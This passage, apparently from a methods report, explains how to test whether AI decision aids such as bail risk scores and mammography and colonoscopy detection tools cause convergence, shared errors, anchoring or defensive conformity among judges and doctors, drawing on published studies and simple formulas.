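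The slope test also becomes less precise as judges' detention rates converge. When the spread of rates halves, the uncertainty in the slope roughly doubles, and restoring the original precision takes about four times as many cases. If every judge detained the same share of defendants, there would be no slope to estimate. A court that finds clear differences in skill before adoption and none afterwards may therefore have lost the ability to detect them.

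The best remedy is to prepare early. An analyst can estimate the prevalence from cases decided before the tool was adopted, when judges still differed, and use that estimate for later cases if the mix of defendants is stable. A court can also withhold the score in a random share of cases, which preserves some of the old variation and allows a direct comparison of cases with and without the score over the same period. In some fields, later tests reveal the truth about nearly every case, so this extrapolation is unnecessary.

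### Shared errors

Better average accuracy does not show how often many deciders make the same mistake on the same case. A tool can make these shared errors more common even while it makes each decider more accurate.

Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of files and the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges are then both wrong on 4% of files, and the majority of a panel of three is wrong on 10.4%. If all the judges start copying a tool that is wrong on 15% of files, each judge's error rate falls by five percentage points. But because they all make the same mistakes, any two judges are both wrong on 15% of files, the panel is also wrong on 15%, and an appeal to a second judge who uses the tool corrects nothing.

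A simple measure for two deciders is

shared error = share of cases both get wrong − (first decider's error rate × second decider's error rate)

This is zero before the tool and about 13 percentage points after it (0.15 − 0.15²). In practice it is rarely zero even without a tool, because some cases are hard for everyone, so the important measure is how it changes.

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors in two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a short workshop on ten cases, each judged whether the lung nodules in 30 CT scans were malignant. The AI was right on 25 of the 30. Surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules and three years of follow-up had confirmed the benign ones, so the right answers did not depend on the judgments of the AI or the trainees.

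He and colleagues first counted, for each scan a trainee got wrong, how many others in the same group also got it wrong. This count is a flawed measure of shared error because it falls whenever people make fewer mistakes of any kind. To deal with this, their second measure used imaginary panels of three trainees. They compared the accuracy of each panel's majority answer with the accuracy it would have had if the members' errors were independent, and they call the shortfall the dependence penalty.

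In the first experiment, 336 trainees received AI help during the workshop, during the 30-scan task, during both or not at all.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Panel accuracy | Panel accuracy if errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
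| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Help during the task cut the penalty by more than half, while help in the workshop alone increased it slightly. High accuracy limits how large the penalty can be, which may explain some of the fall. This limit can't explain the increase, because the workshop-only group was more accurate than the group with no help.

The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, had a similar result. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the remaining 15, where its penalty was 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 for a group that never had the AI. A third group, which saw a simplified version of the AI's output only in the workshop, had a penalty of 5.8 points, even though its members were more accurate than those who had no help.

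A plausible reason is that examples marked up by an AI teach everyone to look for the same features, so they later fail on the same scans. AI help during the task can correct a mistake that most people would otherwise make. Trainees who had the AI only during the task went against its advice about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, so the help did not simply replace their mistakes with the AI's. These trainees were novices competing for cash prizes, with the scan in full view. Busy professionals might check the AI less carefully, in which case they would all repeat its mistakes.

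### When spread and accuracy move together, and when they don't

Radiologists in one breast screening study became more accurate with AI, and their accuracy varied less from one radiologist to another. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025), 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, first alone and then, at least 15 days later, with an AI's markings. Their average true positive rate rose from 69.2% to 84.5%, and its SD across radiologists fell from 15.6 percentage points to 8.1. The false positive rate went from 9.2% to 8.2%. The radiologists caught more cancers without recalling more healthy women, so a change of threshold cannot explain the gain.

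Weaker readers accounted for most of the gain. The half who had found fewer cancers unaided improved by 23.0 percentage points, from 56.7% to 79.7%, while the stronger half improved by 7.4 points, from 81.8% to 89.2%.

Several features of the study probably exaggerate this contrast. The researchers sorted readers by their unaided scores, so the weaker half included some who had scored low by chance and would have scored higher the next time anyway. With only 30 cancers, finding one more by luck raises a reader's rate by 3.3 points. Strong readers also had less room to improve. On the bell-curve scale that corrects for such ceilings, the SD falls from roughly 0.44 to 0.34, a drop of about a quarter rather than a half. Because everyone read the mammograms unaided first, practice could also account for some of the improvement.

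The gain also doesn't show how the radiologists used the AI. Working alone, the AI found 83.3% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the healthy cases. Radiologists who simply copied its answers would have found almost the same share of cancers as the group did, with somewhat more false alarms.

In the apartment-price experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, error and disagreement both fell when people saw a model's predictions. Another version of the experiment is more revealing because its software had no information about true prices, only about how most people ranked the apartments. Participants were asked to look again at pairs that the software identified as ones they had ranked differently from the majority. Their estimates ended up closer to one another and to the true prices than those of people who reviewed their estimates one at a time without help.

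Steering people towards the majority improved accuracy because the majority was roughly right about which apartments cost more. If the majority had been wrong, the same software would still have made people more consistent, but by spreading the majority's mistakes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured inconsistency as each estimate's distance from the group's average, and that distance can shrink even when the average is far from the true price. They could tell that accuracy had improved only because they also had the actual prices.

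Accuracy can also improve for everyone without much convergence. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) studied an AI device that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The US veterans' health service installed it at 42 randomly selected facilities and used 97 others as controls. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities.

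The benefit did not depend on how many adenomas a doctor had been finding before. Dominitz says in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that he had expected the device to help low detectors more, but even doctors who already found adenomas in over 65% of patients improved. If everyone gains about the same amount, the average rises but the spread barely changes, so a hospital that judged the device by whether variance fell would have missed its effect.

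The control group also shows how easily an analyst could credit the device with convergence it did not cause. Among doctors who started with a detection rate below 40%, 55% reached 40% after the device arrived, compared with 20% at the control facilities. Some of the control doctors had presumably had an unlucky first period, and their rates drifted back towards normal.

The spread grew in a much smaller study, *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, which followed three doctors at a rural medical centre. Their combined detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, while the SD of their individual rates rose from 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points. One doctor improved by nine points and another by only two. With a few hundred patients each, chance alone would normally produce an SD of about two points, so the doctors' near-identical rates beforehand were probably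 luck.

Detection rates are only a partial measure of accuracy. A laboratory can check tissue that a doctor removes, but nobody sees the adenomas that the doctor overlooked, so this outcome too is selectively observed. Doctors with the device did not remove more harmless tissue, which counts against the idea that they were simply removing anything suspicious. It is less clear whether the extra adenomas mattered, because the veterans' study had no data on their size. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, much of the extra detection in trials has consisted of very small adenomas, and the long-term benefit is unproven. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 participants in settings where doctors already had high detection rates.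 The trial showed only that detection was no worse with the AI, apart from a gain among people with a positive stool test, which came from very small adenomas.

### Whose answers count as correct

All of these tests need a source of truth independent of the tool. If the people who labelled the tool's training data also provided the "correct" answers, deciders who follow the tool will score well even where those people were wrong.

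Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without. The AI had learned from labels in a public repository. Measured against the repository's labels for the 50 images, the students scored 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

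The researchers then asked a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees to grade the same images without seeing the old labels. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but this gain was not statistically significant in the main test.

The accuracy levels are not comparable, because the 27 images were easier and most of them showed arthritis. The gain is also smaller more because of which images remained than because of corrected labels, since it is similarly small on those 27 under the repository's own labels. Under the repository's labels, the AI raised accuracy between a student's first and final answers by 7.7 points on the 23 ambiguous images and by 2.5 points on the clear ones. Its apparent benefit was therefore largest where experts could not agree on the right answer, and students may have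 been learning the repository's conventions from it on those images.

Baltay and colleagues also tried keeping all 50 images, counting the ambiguous ones first as healthy and then as arthritic. Neither version produced a significant gain. These results suggest that the measured benefit depended on whose judgment counted as the truth. They don't prove that the panel was right and the repository wrong, because the panel's members agreed only slightly more than chance on the exact grades and tended to see more disease than the repository's graders did.

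Many studies of AI in medicine are vulnerable to this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without AI. Twelve of those studies took a group's consensus as the truth, and one took a single senior radiologist's judgment. A tool trained on similar experts' opinions may share their blind spots, although consensus labels are not necessarily contaminated. Biopsies and long follow-up, which the breast-screening and lung studies used, are safer.

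Outcome data that was independent of the AI before adoption can be influenced by it afterward. Suppose a hospital counts missed pneumonia by whether patients come back and receive a diagnosis. If doctors start using the same AI at the second visit, a case that it overlooks twice will never be counted as a miss, and accuracy will seem to improve. In courts, police who can see a defendant's risk score might watch high-scoring people more closely and arrest them more often, which would make the score look more accurate than it is.

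The choice of labels also affects whether following or rejecting the tool counts as a mistake. On the 27 clear knee X-rays, students accepted wrong advice from the AI in 11.4% of decisions by the repository's labels and in 7.8% by the panel's. Both calculations used the same student answers and the same AI advice.

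## Testing for anchoring on the score with override patterns

Outcome data can show that decisions improved after a tool arrived, but deciders who blindly copied an accurate tool would improve too. To learn how deciders use a tool, an analyst has to look at when they follow it and when they override it. Anchoring would show up as deciders giving the tool's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants.

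### How much weight a tool deserves

Suppose a judge and a tool each estimate a defendant's risk. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

warranted weight = judge's error² / (judge's error² + tool's error²)

Each error here is a standard deviation around the true risk. In the table, the judge's error is 10 percentage points.

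| | Tool's error is 8 points | Tool's error is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted weight | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Error if the judge ignores the tool | 10 | 10 |
| Error at the warranted weight | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Error at a weight of 0.9 | 7.3 | 13.5 |

A weight of 0.9 counts as anchoring in both columns. With the better tool, the anchored judge is still much more accurate than one who ignores the tool. Anchoring can therefore raise accuracy when the score is good, though it lowers accuracy with the worse tool.

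The formula can overstate the warranted weight when the judge and the tool rely on the same evidence. Suppose the worse tool's estimate is just the judge's own estimate plus some random error. The tool adds no information, so the warranted weight is zero. A judge who treated it as an independent second opinion would give it a weight of 0.31, which would raise the judge's error from 10 points to 10.6.

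Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the person and the AI share little evidence, the advice helps even people who ignore the overlap. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a stronger one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always better for the person or the AI to decide alone. An analyst therefore has to know how much evidence a tool shares with the deciders, as well as how accurate it is, to say how much weight it deserves.

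### Why the override rate says little

Courts and hospitals rarely record advice weights, but many can count overrides. It isn't safe to read a low override rate as blind obedience or a high one as independent thought.

Suppose two groups of deciders each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that gives the wrong recommendation in 200 of them.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 200 | 120 | 32 |
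| Right recommendations overridden, out of 800 | 40 | 128 |
| Override rate | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 80 | 168 |
| Final errors | 120 | 296 |
| Final error rate | 12% | 29.6% |

The tool alone would be wrong in 20% of cases. The first group does considerably better than that, and the second group would have done better by following the tool every time.

The first group overrides selectively, rejecting 60% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones. The second group overrides 16% of each, as it would if it chose cases at random. When a tool is right 80% of the time, random overrides mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. An override increases the expected number of correct decisions only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right on that case.

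Neither group in the table is necessarily anchored. A third group might override ten wrong recommendations and no right ones, which gives an override rate of 1% and an error rate of 19%. If these deciders would have got 120 of the tool's wrong cases right without it, using the tool led them to get 110 of those cases wrong. If they would have got only those ten right, the tool led to no extra errors on these cases. Override records alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, because they don't show what the deciders would have done without the tool.

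### How much judges differ in following recommendations

Override rates vary widely between judges and between places. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) covers New York City from 2021 to 2023, when the city's tool recommended release without conditions for 77% of people charged with nonviolent felonies and judges granted it to 42%. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges' decisions in these cases matched the recommendations 72% of the time in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn and 39% to 43% in the other three boroughs. Cases and prosecutors also differ between boroughs, so judges may account for only part of this gap.

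New York's judges often overrode a release recommendation when the defendant had unstable housing, earlier warrants or earlier convictions. The tool's score already reflected these factors, so a judge who saw the score and then penalized the defendant for them again was counting the same evidence twice.

Anwar and colleagues studied how often judges follow recommendations to release. Judges who departed from a recommendation often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation between judges unexplained.

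Recidivism rates did not differ between defendants of the judges who followed recommendations most often and defendants of those who followed them least, even though the first group of judges released far more people. If the second group had been picking out dangerous people to detain, their defendants should have reoffended less, so the result counts against their overrides having been selective. It isn't conclusive, because detention can itself lead to later offending, for instance when people lose their jobs, and that could hide some benefit from well-chosen detentions.

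### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because they disagree with its score for a particular defendant, or because they use a different risk threshold, which can lead to overrides even if they agree with every score. Only the first kind of override tests the judge's skill against the tool's.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way to separate the two in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Under the law there, judges are to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so the misconduct rate among released defendants is a fair measure of success. In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release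 and 54% of those to detain.

The method first compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different threshold will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants better than the algorithm will have a lower rate, and one who ranks them worse will have a higher rate.

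The researchers next had to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, because judges detained some of the people it would have released. They took all the defendants at or below a given score cut-off and used the results of the randomly assigned judges to extrapolate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone in the group were released. They did not have to extrapolate far, because some judges released nearly all of the group. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs that covered the judges' actual release rates.

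If the researchers had skipped this step and only assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to be of much use.

They also compared each judge with the algorithm, correcting for chance because some judges had few cases. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

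The two main assumptions held up fairly well. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when they weighted each offence by its social cost, since some judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, so this court's override rates would not have identified its best judges. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges put more weight on details like a missing telephone number, which did little to predict misconduct. They also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was accused of a serious violent crime committed while on release. They cut their release rates by 5.6 points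 over the four shifts after such a case, while the better judges' rates hardly moved.

These results suggest that anchoring was not the main problem in this court. Most of its judges lost accuracy by departing from the algorithm, so on the whole they gave it too little weight. But every judge saw the scores, so the study compares the tool alone with judges who had it. It does not show how the same judges would have done without the tool.

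### What a ban on overrides would lose

A court that looked only at the average might forbid overrides. Variance between judges would then fall to zero, and misconduct in this city would probably fall too. The jail population would barely change, because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and the judges already released 83%.

A ban on overrides would mainly lose the contribution of the best judges. Angelova and colleagues put the judges into two groups, one of which was very likely to do worse than the algorithm. That group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the other group's was 1.5 points below it. The ban would also lose any benefit from what the better judges notice about a defendant's mental health, addiction or finances, unless somebody added that information to the algorithm.

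The court would also lose a possible check on racial disparities. For about a third of the judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than the algorithm's. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps.

Restricting overrides to judges with a good record would keep more of these benefits. Performance is stable enough for this to be worth considering, since the correlation between judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64 after correcting for chance. Identifying the better judges is harder because the estimates for each judge are imprecise, and experience, politics and legal training did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and it predicted worse performance.

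### Recording a judgment before the advice

If deciders record an answer before they see the tool's, an analyst can check whether they changed their minds more often when the tool was right.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people switched to an AI's answer when it contradicted theirs, using ten datasets that included skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, fake news and rearrest predictions. When the AI was right, people switched 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they switched about 20% of the time.

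People were therefore somewhat selective, but they mostly stuck with their first answer. Contradictory advice was right more often than wrong (21% of all cases against 13%), so people would have done better to give it more weight. A hospital that saw only the 20% figure might conclude that its doctors were anchored on the AI, when they were also rejecting most of its corrections.

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, and the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, probably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for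 people. Agreement with a wrong AI therefore doesn't always come from anchoring, since these people never saw its answer.

Asking people for a first answer may itself change their behaviour. Once they have written an answer down, they might defend it, and the measured weight they give the score would then be lower than in ordinary work, where the score is on the screen from the start.

### Jumps at score cut-offs

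Researchers can also use court records to detect the tool's influence. Many tools turn a detailed score into a few categories, so two defendants with almost the same score can get different labels. If judges respond only to the underlying risk, release rates should change smoothly across the boundary between two categories, so a jump there shows that the label itself changes decisions.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The drop was about the same for better and worse judges. It shows that judges who overrode more than half of all detention recommendations were still paying attention to them.

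A jump is evidence of influence, but some of that influence may be justified. Judges in this city saw only a category from 1 to 6, unless they worked out the detailed score themselves. A judge who knows only the category has good reason to expect more risk from a defendant in category 6 than from one in category 5, since category 6 also contains people far above the boundary. The researchers' estimates imply that about 20% of defendants recommended for detention would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 14% of those recommended for release. To demonstrate anchoring, an analyst would need to show that release rates fall more at the boundary than this sort of difference in risk warrants. The jump also combines the effect of the score with that of the recommendation. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can change decisions by changing who gets blamed for a mistake.

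### Arbitrary variation in the score

A more direct test is to change the score at random and see whether decisions move with it. In the model of advice weights, raising the tool's estimate by 10 points raises the final judgment by 10 × w points. Researchers can therefore measure w by changing the score at random, without recording first judgments.

Showing officials a deliberately distorted score for a real applicant or defendant would be unethical. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building two equally defensible models. They worked with a selective American university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The two models used the same method and the same kinds of information but were trained on slightly different historical data.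 They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the two models disagreed substantially, so w was close to zero. If this university's officers had become more alike in their decisions after they began seeing scores, anchoring on the scores would be a poor explanation.

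The result may not carry over to courts. Admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities to consider, and they used the score mainly to decide which files to read early or look at again. The score came with no recommendation, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of it. A bail judge, by contrast, may have only a few minutes, a short report and an explicit instruction to detain.

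If an experiment of this kind found an effect, that would not prove anchoring either, because a score from a reasonably accurate model deserves some weight, even if another model would have given a different score. The analyst would still have to compare the measured w with the warranted weight. This comparison is easiest when the tool is known to be wrong, because deciders who can see the evidence for themselves should then give the score very little weight.

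### Cases the tool gets wrong

Two studies published in 2026 tested radiologists on mammograms that the AI had got wrong. One used the AI's real mistakes and the other used planted ones.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them and wrongly flagged 14 healthy ones. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

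Of the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader caught 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47), which suggests that readers searched less actively.

With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. If they were simply copying the AI, they should have recalled more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the AI, which had marked three spots with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them.

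Another possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone the second time. That would lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy women cleared, as happened here. Measured in standard deviations on a normal curve, sensitivity fell by about 0.8 and the share cleared rose by about 0.5, so a general shift in threshold could account for a good part of the drop in sensitivity. All ten readers worked unaided first and with the AI second, so there was no comparison group that read twice without AI. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did flag could help separate the two explanations, because general reluctance would lower it too, while reliance on the AI would not.

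Whatever the cause, the lower sensitivity could defeat the purpose of having two readers. If readers' errors are independent and each reader catches 71% of these cancers, both miss 8% of them. If each catches 39%, both miss 37%. The agreement rate would barely reveal the problem. It would fall only from 59% to 52%, because readers agree less often when each one's chance of catching a cancer is closer to 50%.

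In the other study, the researchers planted the AI's errors. This approach goes back at least to an experiment that RSNA (2023) described, in which wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy at every level of expertise. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI, and then with an AI and heatmaps of the areas behind its answer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion, which made them wrong but plausible.

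Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after a first reading, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Both rates fell to about 17% when heatmaps were added, though some of that improvement may have come from practice, since the heatmap phase came last.

The second figure is better evidence of influence than the first, because a radiologist who drops a correct answer has clearly been influenced. One who gives the same wrong answer as advice already on the screen might have made that mistake without it, especially when the advice is off by only one category.

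In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the least demanding protection available against anchoring. His own study only weakly supports the recommendation, since wrong advice changed a correct answer about a third of the time even after an independent reading. Recording the first answer is still useful, because it lets an analyst see that the answer changed.

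### From test sets to daily work

When researchers plant errors in a test set or select cases the AI really got wrong, the set contains far more errors than a working hospital would see. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms. The rates within each type of case might carry over to daily work, but an analyst has to weight them by how common each type is there.

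For example, the AI in Brancato and colleagues' study of breast screening missed about 17% of cancers. If readers using it lost 32 points of sensitivity on those cancers, their overall sensitivity would fall by about 5 points. The AI would offset this loss if it raised their sensitivity by just over 6 points on the cancers it did find. Anchoring on an AI like this could easily do more good than harm overall while making readers much more likely to miss a particular kind of cancer.

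The same shift of attention may produce both effects. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they were more accurate. This shift helps unless the AI has missed a cancer in the rest of the breast.

Even the rates within each type of case may differ in practice. In the test set, unaided readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. If the cancers that an AI misses in practice are usually hard for people too, unaided readers would catch fewer of them, and the AI could lead readers to miss fewer cancers that they would otherwise have caught.

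Readers' trust in the AI is also likely to differ between a test and everyday work, though it's hard to say in which direction. Readers who notice a mistake every few images may become wary of the AI, so a test full of errors could understate how much people rely on it at work. The readers in the Radiology study had little experience with AI. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people used to an AI performing well may not notice when a software update makes it worse. But experience with a particular AI could also teach readers where it tends to fail.

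Results from real screening are more encouraging than the planted errors might suggest. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in the MASAI trial of 105,915 women, AI-supported screening led to fewer interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. If reliance on the AI had caused many more missed cancers than it prevented, interval cancers should have become more common. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which general radiologists with an AI detected cancer at a rate similar to that of breast specialists. Neither result rules out anchoring, because the gains on cancers the AI found could outweigh the losses on those it missed.

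When a tool in real use shows wrong scores, researchers can sometimes test for anchoring outside the laboratory. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline where staff saw incorrect risk scores for some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment that found the opposite pattern, with people monitoring an algorithm less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

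A hospital can look for the same thing in its own records. It can compare how often readers caught cancers that the AI missed and later tests revealed, with and without the AI on screen. Such cases are rare, so a single hospital may need years to collect enough. It could speed this up by slipping a few old mammograms with known outcomes into the daily queue, including some that the AI got wrong. No patient is at risk if a reader misses a cancer that doctors treated years ago, and the readers are working at their normal pace, with their normal trust in the AI.

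## Testing for defensive conformity

Defensive conformity means following a recommendation in order to limit blame for a possible mistake, even when the decider's own estimate favors a different decision. A defensive judge still thinks the defendant is fairly safe but detains them to avoid having to explain a release against the tool's recommendation, whereas an anchored judge has come to see the defendant as riskier.

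### How blame moves a threshold

As before, a judge who doesn't worry about blame detains anyone whose risk is above b / (a + b), where a is the harm of a wrongful release and b the harm of a wrongful detention. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add a penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation. Let d be the extra blame for releasing someone the tool said to detain, if that person misbehaves. Let e be the extra blame for detaining someone the tool said to release, if that person would have behaved. The judge now has two thresholds:

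threshold when the tool recommends detention = b / (a + b + d)

threshold when the tool recommends release = (b + e) / (a + b + e)

The table applies this to two judges. Both set b at 1, but one sets a at 1 and the other at 3. Each penalty is 4.

| | Judge who finds the two mistakes equally bad | Judge who finds a wrongful release three times as bad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
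| Tool recommends detention | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| Tool recommends release | 83% | 63% | 21 points |

Without a recommendation, one judge releases a defendant with a 35% risk and the other detains them. If the tool recommends detention, both judges detain. If it recommends release, their thresholds for detention stay almost as far apart, but both are now so high that few of the people recommended for release will exceed either. The judges agree far more often, although neither has changed their estimate of anyone's risk or their view of the harms.

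McLaughlin and Spiess show that if a judge's values already match the public's, the penalty can only make decisions worse, because the judge acts less on what they alone have noticed. If the penalty is large enough, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than having no tool.

In practice, d is probably much larger than e. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out what a person detained against advice would have done. Doctors face a similar imbalance, since an insurer may object to an unnecessary test but a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit.

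The penalty applies only to mistakes, so a judge who is certain that the tool is wrong can override it without fear. Fear of blame for bad outcomes is therefore a poor explanation when deciders follow advice that they know to be wrong. A formal duty to justify every override, however, makes disagreement burdensome even when the judge is right.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky began giving judges defendants' risk levels before it began giving them recommendations, so Albright could separate the effects of the two. The state's tool was a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An official told the judge the level over the phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

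On June 8, 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the risk scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright sets out two theories of how judges should have responded. If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information, bail decisions should not have changed, since judges already knew the risk levels. If recommendations also shift some of the blame for a bad outcome away from judges, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones.

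Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases decided between March 2011 and June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. The broader test compared the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk ones. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, and they rose at every score from 0 to 13.

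The narrower test compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those who scored 13 ("moderate") were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision than those who scored 14 ("high"). The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because people just above the line more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

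The law also made judges consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some of them may have changed their decisions because of the new information. To estimate this effect, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. New use of the levels in the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, which is the 30–40% rise mentioned earlier.

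Albright also checked misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero. Judges hardly need a label to see that they are low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose in this group too, from 66% by about 15 percentage points.

The data cover less than three months before the law, and the 30–40% range doesn't account for sampling error in the figures used to calculate it. Still, several comparisons support the same conclusion, so it is fairly safe to say that the recommendations changed decisions in some way other than by providing information about risk.

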